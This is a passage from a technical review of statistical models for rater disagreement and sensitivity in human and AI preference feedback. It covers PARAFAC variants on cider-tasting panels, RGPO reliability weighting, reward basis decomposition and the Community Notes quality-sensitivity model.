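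In principle, the second stage could restore individual differences by giving each human a separate set of loadings. However, the factors would be those that the automated judges respond to, so a quality that only people notice would have no factor of its own. The model would also have to estimate twelve numbers for each person (ten loadings and two cutoffs), and the median participant in PRISM made only 19 comparisons.

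## Whether raters share the same underlying factors

PARAFAC gives every rater the same output and attribute loadings, so comparing the raters' own loadings makes sense only if they all respond to the same factors. Romano and colleagues warn that this assumption becomes doubtful when a panel is poorly trained or the samples differ only subtly. Both problems are common in AI feedback, where raters have little training and the two answers in a pair may be very similar. Even trained tasters, the most favourable case, share some factors more clearly than others.

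### Seven assessors and ten ciders

Wilderjans and Cariou (2016), in *CLV3W*, analysed seven trained assessors' scores for ten ciders on ten attributes, including sweet, bitter, pungent and odour strength. They first centred each assessor's scores and rescaled them so that every assessor had the same total variance. This removes differences in overall sensitivity but not in the relative weight of each factor.

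In a two-factor PARAFAC model, the first factor mainly contrasted sweet, fruity and perfumed with alcohol. The assessors' loadings on it ranged from 0.30 to 0.43. If the squared loadings add up to 1, seven identical assessors would each have a loading of 0.38, so the panel came close to full agreement. The rescaling may partly explain why the loadings were similar in size, but it can't have given them the same direction. The second factor contrasted intensity and fruitiness with pungency, and assessor 5 had a lower loading on it than the others.

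The researchers then applied their own method, which sorts the attributes into groups and fits a one-factor PARAFAC model to each group. For an attribute $j$ in group $q$, the model is

$$x_{ijk} = b_j\, t_{iq}\, w_{kq} + e_{ijk}$$

where $t_{iq}$ is the loading of output $i$ on the group's factor, $b_j$ is the attribute's loading and $w_{kq}$ is the weight that rater $k$ gives to the factor. The procedure starts from some grouping and fits the factors. It then moves each attribute to the group whose factor describes it best, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

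When the attributes were split into two groups, one had seven attributes, mostly of taste, and the other had intensity, odour strength and pungency. The assessors again agreed on the taste factor. On the other factor, assessors 1 and 5 had low weights and assessors 3 and 6 had high ones. Only assessor 5 had stood out in the PARAFAC model, because the second factor in that model was a different mixture of attributes. Whether assessor 1 seems to need more training therefore depends on how the analyst defines the second factor.

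The grouping itself was hard to find. Of 50 random starts, only five reached the best solution, and the runs ended in 13 different groupings. These are four of them:

| Attributes in the smaller group | Number of starts | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity, odour strength, pungent | 5 | 428.66 |
| Intensity, odour strength, bitter | 7 | 433.10 |
| Intensity, odour strength | 1 | 435.71 |
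| Intensity, pungent, fruity | 9 | 467.22 |

The three best groupings fit almost equally well and differ only in where they put bitter and pungent. The most common result was 9 percent worse than the best. A single run from a random start had about a one-in-ten chance of finding the best grouping, but a run started from a standard clustering of the attributes found it directly.

Wilderjans and Cariou describe the unequal weights as panel disagreement, but by the definitions used here, the weights could equally reflect differences in sensitivity. Both models give all assessors the same factors, so an assessor who hardly notices pungency and one who uses the word to mean something else can each get a low weight. To distinguish the two cases, an analyst can look for a pattern in the residuals or fit a model that allows the factors to vary between assessors.

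### Models with looser assumptions

CLV3W is less flexible than PARAFAC in one respect, since it ties each attribute to a single factor. However, it relaxes an assumption in some older methods, which gave each assessor one overall weight for agreement with the panel. Wilderjans and Cariou object that an assessor may agree with the panel on one factor and disagree totally on another. *Consumer segmentation in multi-attribute product evaluation by means of non-negatively constrained CLV3W* (Cariou and Wilderjans, 2018) adapted the method to consumers, grouping the people instead of the attributes. This departs further from the premise of shared factors, because each group can have its own factor.

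Tucker3 relaxes the premise by allowing any output factor to affect any attribute factor:

$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sum_{r} g_{pqr}\, a_{ip}\, b_{jq}\, c_{kr} + e_{ijk}$$

The numbers $g_{pqr}$, called the core, determine how strongly each combination of an output factor, an attribute factor and a rater factor contributes to the scores. Suppose an output has a loading of 2 on accuracy and 0 on style. One rater scores it 2 points above average for correctness and exactly average for writing. A second rater is so impressed by the accuracy that they also score the writing 1 point above average. Tucker3 can represent this spill-over by linking accuracy to the writing scores for the second rater only. PARAFAC can't represent it with the same two factors, because it requires accuracy to affect the same attributes for every rater.

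A drawback of Tucker3 is that a rater no longer has one number for sensitivity to accuracy. Kemifokus' *tucker3 kan handtere alle typer af multivejsdata* ("Tucker3 can handle all types of multi-way data"), a Danish introduction that uses the cheese panel's scores, recommends the model for exploring data. It says each set of loadings is easy to interpret separately but advises care in linking them through the core.

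PARAFAC2 keeps one sensitivity per rater and factor but lets raters differ in how they see the outputs:

$$X_k \approx A_k D_k B^\top, \qquad A_k^\top A_k \text{ the same for every rater}$$

Here $X_k$ is rater $k$'s table of scores, with a row for each output and a column for each attribute. All raters share the attribute loadings $B$, and $D_k$ has rater $k$'s sensitivities on its diagonal. The output loadings $A_k$ can differ between raters, so two raters can disagree about which outputs are clear, as long as clarity affects the same attributes for both.

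The condition on $A_k^\top A_k$ fixes the angles between the factors, so if accuracy and style are uncorrelated across the outputs for one rater, they must be uncorrelated for every rater. According to *Probabilistic PARAFAC2* (2018), the model without this condition would be as flexible as a principal component analysis of all the raters' tables joined together, so an analyst could blend the factors freely. *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes* (2021) explains that the condition makes the factors unique if there are enough tables (here, enough raters).

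The condition also makes the model practical to fit. It allows each $A_k$ to be written as $P_k F$, where $F$ is common to all raters and the columns of $P_k$ are at right angles to each other and have length 1. As *Early soft and flexible fusion of EEG and fMRI via tensor decompositions* (2020) shows, this gives

$$P_k^\top X_k \approx F D_k B^\top$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary PARAFAC model, so the analyst can alternate between finding the best $P_k$ for each rater and fitting PARAFAC to the transformed tables.

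Rater F reads "helpful" as "brief", and F's helpfulness scores for the three outputs, after centring, are −1, 2 and −1. If helpfulness is the only factor, PARAFAC2 can give F exactly this pattern of output loadings. But suppose the raters also score conciseness, and the model has one factor for each attribute. For most raters, the two factors have patterns at right angles to each other. F would need the same pattern for both, but PARAFAC2 requires the angle between the patterns to be the same for every rater. PARAFAC2 can therefore describe raters who find the same quality in different outputs, but not a rater who treats two qualities as one when most raters distinguish them.

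It also loses some of the evidence about direction that the signs of PARAFAC's rater loadings provide. As *tPARAFAC2* (2024) describes, reversing the signs of both a rater's sensitivity and their output loadings can leave the fit unchanged. To find reversed raters, the analyst has to compare their output loadings with everyone else's.

Romano and colleagues tried PARAFAC2 on scores for organic milk. They found it very useful for revealing disagreement about particular attributes and detecting unusual assessors, and it improved the description of the samples. They prefer PARAFAC when the panel agrees well, because its solutions are more stable and PARAFAC2 then adds no information. PARAFAC2 is less stable because it has many more loadings. For the cider data, two-factor PARAFAC has (10 + 10 + 7) × 2 = 54 loadings, while PARAFAC2 has 174 because each of the seven assessors has 20 personal output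 loadings. The PARAFAC2 constraint removes only 18 degrees of freedom.

PARAFAC is the special case of PARAFAC2 in which all the $A_k$ are equal, so the best PARAFAC2 solution always fits at least as well, and an analyst can't choose between the two by fit alone. It would be fairer to fit both models to one session and see which better predicts the same raters' scores in another, but most AI feedback has no second session.

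### When "helpful" means different things

Untrained raters have not discussed what the attributes mean. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. Averaging the three raters' scores then combines three different qualities, and the result may not describe any of them well.

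Repeat tests can't detect the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be as consistent as rater F was and will appear to be a reliable judge of helpfulness.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend three kinds of test that can detect when groups of raters interpret the same question differently. In one of them, differential item functioning analysis, an analyst matches cases that should be equivalent and checks whether the groups still answer a question differently. For example, the analyst could take outputs that two groups of raters score equally for factual detail and for warmth. If one group still gives the warmer outputs higher marks for helpfulness, the groups probably mean different things by "helpfulness".

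The analyst can also fit a factor model to each group and compare the attribute loadings. Helpfulness might load at 0.9 on a factor for factual content in one group and at 0.2 in the other. Finally, researchers can interview raters about how they understood the criteria. The two statistical tests need several attributes, enough raters in each group and a reasonable guess about which groups to compare. None of these is available when the data contain only single overall choices by anonymous raters.

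Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalised models may be appropriate if raters have different values, but that the developer should rewrite the question if raters have understood it differently.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two corpora in which several people judged each pair of answers. By their definition, annotators' preferences diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded every likely cause. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error.

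| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Some of these causes fit the shared-factor premise better than others. Two raters who disagree about length can both see which answer is longer, but one prefers it and the other prefers the shorter one. PARAFAC can represent them with loadings of opposite sign on a shared factor. Disagreement caused by an unclear prompt is harder to reconcile with the premise, because raters who understand the request differently are judging success at different tasks. For example, one user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One answer described such a server, and the other began to act like one.

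The percentages are rough. Three of the researchers classified the same pairs and agreed moderately well (kappa just under 0.6), and they inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the annotators.

### One true preference

Many training methods nevertheless treat disagreement as error. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose one called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They assume that every comparison has a true preference, which can be the first answer, the second answer or a tie. They describe this preference as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct judgement, but the method still counts departures from it as mistakes.

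Each rater $k$ has a table of probabilities $C^{(k)}$, whose entry $C^{(k)}_{ty}$ is the probability that the rater gives label $y$ when the true preference is $t$. If $\pi_t$ is the overall share of comparisons with true preference $t$, the probability of $t$ given the raters' labels for comparison $i$ is

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_k C^{(k)}_{t,\,y_{ik}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_k C^{(k)}_{t',\,y_{ik}}}$$

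For example, a rater who is right 90 percent of the time chooses A, and two raters who are each right 60 percent of the time choose B. If there are no ties and both answers are equally likely to be better before the ratings, multiplying the probabilities of the three choices gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80 percent, so the one reliable rater outweighs the other two.

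Because how often each rater is right isn't known in advance, the method alternates between estimating the true preferences from the current tables and updating the tables to match those estimates. A rater's reliability is the average of the three probabilities of giving the correct label.

Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer, ignoring ties, the agreement score is

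$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

The score is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A formula then turns the score into a training weight. In its simplest version, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair has a weight of 0.5, so contested pairs still have some influence. The method drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with three existing training methods on two language models and the two corpora that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied. Across three performance measures, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results, and the other four fell slightly. The following results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They are win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, and the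 AlpacaEval rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident judgments | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from estimating reliability. This may be partly because this step removes many doubtful pairs, since it raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12 to 29 percent. Simply removing pairs that annotators had labeled with low confidence achieved about half of the gain on Arena-Hard but much less on AlpacaEval.

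The reliability scores are less convincing. In MultiPref, the researchers traced the very low scores mainly to annotators who had labelled only a few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of judgments as if it were one annotator. The score for the fourth position describes whoever happened to be listed fourth, and some pairs have more judgments than others, so differences between positions may partly reflect different pairs. Better results on HelpSteer2 therefore can't show that the method has identified reliable people.

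The method can give raters low reliability scores for consistently holding a minority preference. Suppose ten raters judge many pairs, half of which differ only in accuracy and half only in length. All ten prefer accurate answers, but seven prefer longer answers and three prefer shorter ones. The method treats the majority's choices as the true preferences. Leaving ties aside, it gives the seven a reliability of 1 and the three a reliability of 0.5, though all ten are consistent. On the pairs that differ in length, a vote of 70 to 30 percent then counts as 82 to 18. If every pair differed only in length, the three would have a reliability of zero, and the same vote would count as unanimous.

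### Common and individual tastes

Another way to read disagreement is that raters share some tastes and differ in others. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, start from the same shared basis rewards as LoRe but divide each rater's weights into two parts:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

All raters share the weights $\bar{w}$, and $\delta_u$ is rater $u$'s departure from them. Suppose the common weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity. A rater with departures of 0 and −1 has weights of 1 and −0.5, so this rater gives accuracy the common weight but prefers longer answers. A penalty keeps the departures small unless the rater's choices support larger ones. The individual weights depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, so the researchers interpret only the combined directions $V\bar{w}$ and $V(\bar{w}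 + \delta_u)$, which are the same in any basis.

To find out how much individual tastes matter, they fitted the model and compared its predictions on held-out choices before and after setting every individual term $\delta_u$ to zero. In Community Alignment, the corpus from Zhang and colleagues, they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The common weights raised accuracy about 3 points above the original reward model's 64 percent. Removing the individual terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 point, well within the margin of error. The individual terms gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

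The researchers tried several ways to improve predictions by modelling individual tastes. Removing the penalty didn't help, nor did keeping only people with at least 200 comparisons. For 60 new people, learning individual terms from five comparisons each made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the common weights alone.

They also tested whether the method could find individual tastes when these existed. In artificial data with 60 simulated people, one shared direction predicted 52 percent of choices, while each person's own direction predicted 91 percent. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM participants, a shared direction predicted 57 percent of choices and personal directions predicted 88 percent. The method can therefore detect some individual differences, so the null result isn't due to a complete inability to find them. But the planted preferences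 were strong and lay along directions that the model could represent. The researchers acknowledge that the method could have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the reward model encodes differently.

Their work also casts doubt on LoRe's published accuracies, probably including the 71 percent on PRISM. The released code formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its formatting. After the researchers corrected this, LoRe's accuracy in their tests fell from about 98 to about 59 percent, roughly the same as the original reward model's.

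In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) got a more positive result on Community Alignment. They trained a small network to describe how the two answers in each pair differ, using a few of 32 readable features such as "uses emojis" or "emphasises eco-friendly options". Giving each annotator their own weights on selected subjective features improved predictions of their held-out choices, even with only a few examples per annotator. One possible reason for the difference is that a handful of well-chosen features leaves less to estimate than a general basis does.

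Annotators explained some of their choices in writing, and 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features that distinguished the pair, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen features. A language model judged the matches, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that many annotators were responding to differences that others could recognise too.

A dataset can only show raters' preferences about qualities that vary between the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and often differed in tone or in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers, which differed more in content. If no pair contrasts a religious answer with a secular one, raters who would disagree about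 religion will look alike, so finding a common factor doesn't show that people share their other standards.

### Should dissenters count for less?

The case for giving less weight to raters who depart from the majority rests on four claims:

1. Each comparison has one right answer.
2. The majority is more likely than the minority to find it.
3. A rater who often disagrees with the majority is therefore unreliable.
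4. Giving that rater less weight on every question improves the result.

Some comparisons have one right answer, for example when only one of two calculations is correct. Many have several, as the disagreements about length and format show. An unclear prompt can have a right answer for each reasonable reading. A developer building one chatbot for everyone still has to choose between these answers, and following the majority is a defensible way to do so. But this is a choice about whose preferences to serve, not a reason to call the other raters unreliable.

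When a question has a right answer, a majority vote finds it more often than a single rater does if raters make independent errors and are each right more than half the time. Five raters who are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 84 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is correct only 32 percent of the time, so voting makes a shared misunderstanding worse. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) describes a case where this could happen. Most annotators may miss coded insults that only members of the targeted group recognise, in which case the minority is right because it knows more.

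In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether disagreement implies unreliability. They used two datasets in which everyone answered every question and earlier checks had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. One had 123 annotators judging the safety of conversations, and the other had 207 crowd workers answering questions about their work. They ranked the annotators with three common measures of quality and removed the lowest-ranked.

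The filters often removed sincere dissenters and left spammers in place. On the survey of crowd workers, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone would have. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random. Someone who always gives the most common answer can often agree with the majority. Removing more than about 5 percent of annotators generally moved the average answer away from that of the genuine participants. The evidence comes from only two data sets, but it suggests that a low agreement score is a poor reason to exclude someone.

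In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested models that estimate annotators' reliability and the true answers together, including Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, on which RGPO's estimation step is based. They simulated 150 annotators, 20 percent of whom formed a minority that sincerely disagreed with the majority about some items. As the share of such items grew, the standard models still recovered the majority's answers but became increasingly inaccurate about the minority's.

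Their own model estimates a separate true answer for each group. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard model called MACE. However, it needs to know each annotator's group, and it still assumes that everyone within a group shares the same true answer. *Are we chasing ghosts?* reports that some of the polarisation among annotators can't be attributed to any group, known or unknown. Grouping can protect some dissenters, but not those who differ from everyone else in their group.

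An unreliable rater may be unreliable only on certain questions. The cider assessors who had low weights for odour and pungency agreed with the panel about taste, and a single overall weight would have reduced their influence on taste as well. RGPO has the same weakness, because a rater who differs only about length also loses influence on accuracy. Separate weights for each factor would avoid this, but estimating them requires more data from each rater.

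RGPO's better benchmark results don't show that a chatbot improves for the people whose judgments it gives less weight. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such judges consistently pick one answer as better even when people disagree. A chatbot that moved closer to the majority's taste could therefore score higher while serving the minority worse. To detect this, developers would have to ask the raters given less weight to compare its answers with those of a chatbot trained with equal weight on everyone's judgments.

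## Whether sensitivity is a stable trait of untrained raters

Giving raters different weights makes sense only if the differences between them last. If a rater responds strongly to quality in one batch of items but weakly in the next, a weight based on the first batch is useless for the second. The largest test of this comes from Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking programme of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) studies ratings of notes on political posts from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Its dataset leaves out raters and notes with ten ratings or fewer, and contains about 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes by 412,381 people, an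 average of 109 per person and 123 per note.

### A model with quality and ideology

Raters often like notes that suit their political side. The programme's original model, which *Birdwatch* (2022) sets out, therefore has one term for a note's quality and another for the match between the rater's politics and the note's. It gives every rater the same sensitivity to quality. Goyal and colleagues let sensitivity vary:

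$$y_{ik} = \mu + \alpha_k + \rho_k q_i + \gamma_k g_i + e_{ik}$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is rater $k$'s rating of note $i$ (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful), $\mu$ is the mean and $\alpha_k$ is the rater's level. The note's quality is $q_i$, and $\rho_k$ is the rater's sensitivity to it. The ideology term is the product of the rater's political position $\gamma_k$ and the note's position $g_i$. Suppose the mean is 0.6 and a rater has a level of 0.1, a sensitivity of 1.5 and a position of −0.5. For a note with a quality of 0.2 and a position of 0.4, the predicted rating is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.8. The model is the assessor model with an ideology term, except that the error variance is the same for every rater.

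The equation itself doesn't determine which term is "quality" and which is "ideology". Suppose there are two political camps, with positions of 1 and −1, and everyone has a sensitivity of 1. A note with a quality of 0.3 and a position of 0.1 then scores 0.4 above average in the first camp and 0.2 above average in the second. An analyst could equally use "what the first camp likes" (0.4) and "what the second camp likes" (0.2) as the two factors, and the predictions would be the same. If the analyst then labelled the first of these factors "quality", everyone in the second camp would have a sensitivity of zero.

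The researchers use three conventions to keep the terms apart. Sensitivities can't be negative, and a penalty pulls them towards 1. Positions can have either sign, and a penalty pulls them towards 0. Fitting starts with every sensitivity fixed at 1, which excludes the alternative description above, and then alternates between updating the sensitivities and updating everything else for five rounds. Because sensitivities can't be negative, the model can't distinguish a reversed rater from an indifferent one.

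The zero point of the political scale also affects the estimated quality of notes. Suppose three raters have a position of 1 and a fourth has a position of −1. A note whose quality and position are both 0.2 scores 0.4 above average with the three and exactly average with the fourth. Lowering every rater's position by 0.5 and raising the note's quality to 0.3 gives the same predictions. The penalty on the raters' positions is smaller in this second version, because their squares add up to 3 instead of 4, so fitting the model adds some quality to a note that the larger camp likes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the original model recovers the true quality of notes if raters report honestly and the analyst knows their average position, which nobody knows in practice.

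### Comparing two halves of a rater's record

To test whether sensitivity is stable, Goyal and colleagues randomly split the ratings of every rater with at least 20 ratings into two halves. They subtracted the mean, the rater's level and the ideology term, then calculated the slope of the remainder against note quality in each half. If all raters were equally sensitive, the two slopes would be uncorrelated across raters. The correlation was 0.41, and 0.39 after controlling for ideology.

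| Ratings per rater | Raters | Correlation between halves | Estimated reliability of the full slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 | 137,551 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 50 to 100 | 76,434 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100 to 200 | 49,024 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 200 to 500 | 32,387 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 500 or more | 14,935 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The last column, which isn't in the study, applies a standard formula from psychological testing, $2r/(1+r)$, because a full record is twice as long as each half. A reliability of 0.49 means about half of the variation between the measured slopes is real and the rest is noise.

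The researchers also compared the spread of slopes with what chance would produce. The slopes of the middle half of raters spanned a range of 0.50. When the researchers shuffled the raters' names among the ratings, this range averaged 0.25, and none of 100 shuffles came near 0.50. Raters therefore differ in something that persists from one half of their ratings to the other.

The slope is poorly measured, though, for raters who judge only a few dozen items. In the group with 20 to 50 ratings, the spread of slopes and their reliability imply a typical error of about 0.36. The average slope is about 1, so a rater with a measured slope of 1 could easily have a true slope of 0.4 or 1.6. If a developer dropped the tenth of raters with the lowest measured slopes, fewer than half of those dropped would actually be in the least sensitive tenth, assuming that slopes and errors are normally distributed.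 With 500 or more ratings per rater, more than 80 percent would be.

The reliability of a rater's slope is roughly $n/(n+35)$, where $n$ is the number of ratings they made. This formula matches the last column to within 0.03 if typical raters in the five groups made about 32, 70, 140, 300 and 1,000 ratings. The fit suggests that very active raters have more reliable slopes mainly because they supplied more data. By the same formula, reliability would be 0.35 for the median PRISM participant, who made 19 comparisons, and 0.66 for the median annotator in the corpus from Zhang and colleagues, who made 67. These figures are probably too high, because a Community Notes slope relies on quality estimates from about 123 raters per note, whereas no two PRISM participants judged the same item.

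*Needle in a Haystack* (2022) supports the same conclusion with evidence from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who rated summaries, four to a task. A worker had to finish at least eight tasks, or 32 summaries, before the researchers could tell the ratings from random noise. Telling ratings from noise is much easier than measuring how sensitive the worker is.

The fitting procedure allows for short records by pulling each estimate towards 1. With $d_{ik}$ for what remains of a rating after subtraction of the mean, the level and the ideology term, the estimate is

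$$\hat\rho_k = \max\left(0, \frac{\sum_i q_i d_{ik} + \lambda}{\sum_i q_i^2 + \lambda}\right)$$

At the study's settings, $\lambda$ is about 2.2. Suppose that notes typically have a quality 0.2 above or below zero, and that a rater's ratings alone give a slope of 0.5. After 30 ratings the estimated slope is (0.6 + 2.2)/(1.2 + 2.2) = 0.82, and after 500 it is 0.55. Most annotators with a few dozen ratings would therefore get a weight close to everyone else's. This is sensible, but it means the developer gains little from estimating sensitivity.

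### Why predictable raters are not always informative

A simpler approach is to give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well. Alimohammadi and colleagues fit the original Community Notes model, calculate each rater's average squared residual, and fit the model again, weighting each rater by the inverse of that average. They want to protect raters who disagree with the majority, since the programme rewards agreement with the final outcome. A rater who consistently disagrees has small residuals once the model accounts for their politics, and so keeps their influence.

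Goyal and colleagues object that this rewards the wrong people. The original model assumes a sensitivity of 1, so the residual of someone who ignores quality is the negative of the note's quality. If quality varies little, that residual is small. The following example uses a quality variance of 0.04.

| Rater | True sensitivity | Error variance | Residual variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
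| Always answers "helpful" | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Rates only by political side | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Responds to quality, with some error | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 11 |

The two raters who contribute no information about quality each get more than twice the weight of the one who contributes some. In the real data, weights based on residuals rose sharply with how politically extreme a rater was, but the fitted sensitivities were almost unrelated to extremity (correlation −0.08).

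When Alimohammadi and colleagues forecast ratings a week ahead, their weights lowered the average error by 5.7 percent and the median error by 28 percent. But committed partisans are easy to predict, so a model that gives them more weight can forecast ratings better without measuring quality better. The gap between the two figures fits this explanation, because it means small errors shrank a lot while large ones changed little.

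If raters differ in both sensitivity $\rho_k$ and error variance $\sigma_k^2$, the best weight for rater $k$ is $\rho_k/\sigma_k^2$. Alimohammadi and colleagues estimate $\sigma_k^2$ and treat $\rho_k$ as 1 for everyone, while Goyal and colleagues estimate $\rho_k$ and treat $\sigma_k^2$ as equal across raters. Weighting by sensitivity alone gives too much weight to a sensitive rater who is also erratic. Rater G from the earlier example, whose sensitivity and error standard deviation are both 2, would get twice the weight of rater H, for whom both are 1, though the best weight for G is half of H's.

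### How much weighting by sensitivity gains

When errors are equal, it is easy to work out the gain. Suppose $n$ raters judge a note of quality $q$. After subtraction of the other terms, rater $k$'s rating is $d_k = \rho_k q + e_k$, and every error has variance $\sigma^2$. An estimate with equal weights divides the sum of the ratings by the sum of the sensitivities. The best estimate weights each rating by its rater's sensitivity:

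$$\hat q_{\text{equal}} = \frac{\sum_k d_k}{\sum_k \rho_k}, \qquad \hat q_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_k \rho_k d_k}{\sum_k \rho_k^2}$$

Their variances are $n\sigma^2/(\sum_k\rho_k)^2$ and $\sigma^2/\sum_k\rho_k^2$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q_{\text{equal}})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q_{\text{weighted}})} = \frac{n\sum_k\rho_k^2}{(\sum_k\rho_k)^2} = 1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\rho)}{\operatorname{mean}(\rho)^2}$$

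With two raters whose sensitivities are 1.5 and 0.5, the variance is $2\sigma^2/4 = 0.5\sigma^2$ without weighting and $\sigma^2/2.5 = 0.4\sigma^2$ with it. The ratio is 1.25, so weighting achieves the same precision with 20 percent fewer ratings. If all raters are equally sensitive, weighting gives no gain.

To measure the saving on real notes, Goyal and colleagues chose a series of dates in October 2024 and fitted both models to all the ratings made before each date. They then kept the raters' values fixed and estimated the quality of notes that first appeared in the following two days and eventually received at least 200 ratings. They compared each model's estimates from random samples of a note's ratings with the same model's estimate from a later fit.

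| Ratings used | Error, equal weights | Error, weighted by sensitivity | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 27% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 26% |
| 80 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 30% |
| 160 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 40% |

The formula can't explain a saving of 26 to 40 percent. A tenth of the fitted sensitivities are below 0.79 and a tenth are above 1.21, which implies a variance of about 0.03 and a saving of about 3 percent. The penalty narrows the spread of the fitted values, but even the wider spread that the split-half results imply for the least active group would give a saving of only about 11 percent. A saving of 26 percent would require a standard deviation of about 0.6. The formula also predicts the same percentage saving at every sample size, but the measured saving rises at larger sizes.

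Most of the saving must therefore have another source. Some of it may come from how the models were evaluated, because each model's target is its own later estimate. A model that settled quickly on wrong values would do well, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage over X's actual programme, which does not weight all raters equally. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, X's final scoring leaves out people with fewer than ten ratings and those whose score for matching past outcomes is below 0.66.

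### What the slope measures

As in the assessor model, the quality estimates come from the raters' own judgments, so sensitivity means how strongly a rater responds to what the crowd considers a good note. Goyal and colleagues argue that an expert who spots a real flaw that most raters miss will still gain a high sensitivity value once later ratings agree, but this depends on the crowd eventually recognising the flaw.

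Some evidence suggests that raters judge notes on completeness as well as accuracy. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was hard to check, raters were more likely to say the note on it missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or badly sourced. A note's estimated quality may therefore partly reflect how completely anyone could have answered the claim.

Goyal and colleagues tested their method on artificial ratings, for which they knew the right answers. They kept the real pattern of who rated which note but drew the notes' quality and the raters' characteristics at random. Good raters all had a sensitivity of 1. Bad raters had a sensitivity of 0 and either rated by political side, rated at random or always gave the same answer.

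| Share of bad raters | Error in quality, equal weights | Error in quality, weighted by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.111 |
| 30% | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| 50% | 0.324 | 0.204 |

A randomly chosen good rater had a higher fitted sensitivity than a randomly chosen bad one at least 95 percent of the time. In a related test, the researchers replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 real raters with bad ratings of a similar kind. These raters' fitted sensitivities averaged 0.48 to 0.62, compared with 1.00 to 1.12 for the rest.

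These results show that the method doesn't merely converge faster on a wrong target, at least when the crowd's errors are independent and the model is roughly right. They also show that it is much easier to find raters who ignore quality altogether than to rank ordinary raters. But the simulation includes no raters of intermediate sensitivity and no mistake that most raters share, so it can't show that the method measures degrees of sensitivity or that the crowd's standard is correct.

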